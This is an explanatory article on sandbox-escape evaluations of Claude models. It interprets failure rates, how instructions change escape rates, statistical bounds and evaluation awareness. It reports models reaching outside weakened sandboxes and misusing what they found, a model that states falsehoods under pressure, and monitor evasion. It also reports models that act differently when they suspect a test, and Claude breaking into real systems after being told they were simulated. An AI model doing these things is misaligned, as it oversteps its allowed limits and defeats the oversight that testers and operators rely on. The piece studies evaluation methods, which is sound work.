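A *sandbox* is a closed-off computing environment that limits which files and networks an AI agent can reach. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports results from a test with more than 1,800 scenarios in which the sandbox had deliberate weaknesses. Mythos 5 used material from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios (about 700), and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% (fewer than 60). That drop is far too large to be chance. Opus 5.5 scored 3.3%, but its gap from Mythos 5.2 is about four scenarios and means very little.

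These figures support the claim that Mythos 5.2 is much less likely than Mythos 5 to use outside material in scenarios like these. The headline *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) makes nearly the same claim. The test doesn't support the general claim that Mythos 5.2 is twelve times safer.

In a second Anthropic test, Siren, the failure rate depends heavily on what counts as a failure. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, gave models routine tasks in weakened sandboxes and placed something useful just outside. According to Faisal, Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios. But they misused what they found, in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed, in only 0.6% to 1.6% of scenarios, compared with 25.8% for Mythos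 5. A critic and a company could therefore report very different failure rates for the newest models, both truthfully.

The models were also 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside the sandbox when their instructions named it and listed six rules about its limits. In five of the six models, the rate fell by 23 to 26 percentage points when the testers removed text that gave the model broad authority or told it to search thoroughly. Removing deadlines and warnings about costs changed the rate by 6 points at most. Comparing two companies' sandbox scores is therefore of little use unless both gave their models similar instructions.

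With all of Anthropic's protective measures in place, five of the six models had no misaligned use in more than 1,700 scenarios. If the scenarios were independent, the upper bound on the rate of misaligned use would be about 0.18%. But the scenarios were combinations of tasks and pressures in only 26 sandboxes. At the other extreme, if a model always behaved the same way in a given sandbox, there would be only 26 trials and the bound would be 11%. The right bound is probably between these two, and it applies only to sandboxes and tasks like these.

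The Chinese news report *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) says that Anthropic has not fully established why the newer models do better. Its researchers think training on how to respect boundaries may have helped. If so, the improvement may be smaller for boundaries unlike those in the training, such as a colleague's private messages.

A model can also improve in one way while falling short in another. Mythos 5.1 misused outside material in 12.7% of Siren scenarios, about half the rate of Mythos 5. But Anthropic found it less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, because it more often followed instructions to say things it knew to be false. An office worried about unauthorised actions could reasonably prefer Mythos 5.1 to Mythos 5, but one that relies on accurate progress reports should first check how honest the model is on the office's own tasks.

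### When a model suspects a test

All of these results are harder to interpret if a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in one test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

That figure doesn't show that the model behaved well because it suspected a test. To see why the difference matters, imagine a model that misbehaves in 1% of cases when it suspects a test and in 30% when it does not. If it suspects a test in 96% of test cases, its measured failure rate is

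0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 30% = 2.2%.

If it suspects a test in only 10% of real uses, its failure rate there is

0.10 × 1% + 0.90 × 30% = 27.1%.

A different model might misbehave in 2.2% of cases whether or not it suspects a test. It would get the same test score, and its failure rate in use would also be 2.2%. Knowing both the score and the 96% isn't enough to tell these two models apart.

Testers could compare cases with and without voiced suspicion. But if the model voiced suspicion in 96% of 300 trials, only 12 trials without it would remain. Even with no failures in those 12, the upper bound on the model's failure rate in such cases would be 22%. A model may also suspect a test without writing it down. Apollo Research (2026), which studies deception by AI systems, expects this problem to grow because more capable models should be better at hiding what they have noticed. According to its system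 card, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra already shows more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor and, in some tests, is better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

A model that suspects it is being tested may look either safer or more dangerous than it is. In the four incidents that Anthropic found in its transcripts, Claude broke into real systems after testers had told it that everything was simulated. A model may attack a system more readily if it believes that nobody can get hurt, so these incidents may make Claude look more dangerous than it is in ordinary use. The tests did not sample ordinary use, so they can't settle the question.

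Suspicion also affects comparisons between models. If Mythos 5 rarely suspected a test in the sandbox scenarios and Mythos 5.2 usually did, part of the fall from 39% to 3.1% could come from better recognition of tests. To rule this out, testers would need scenarios that both models are equally likely to take for real work.
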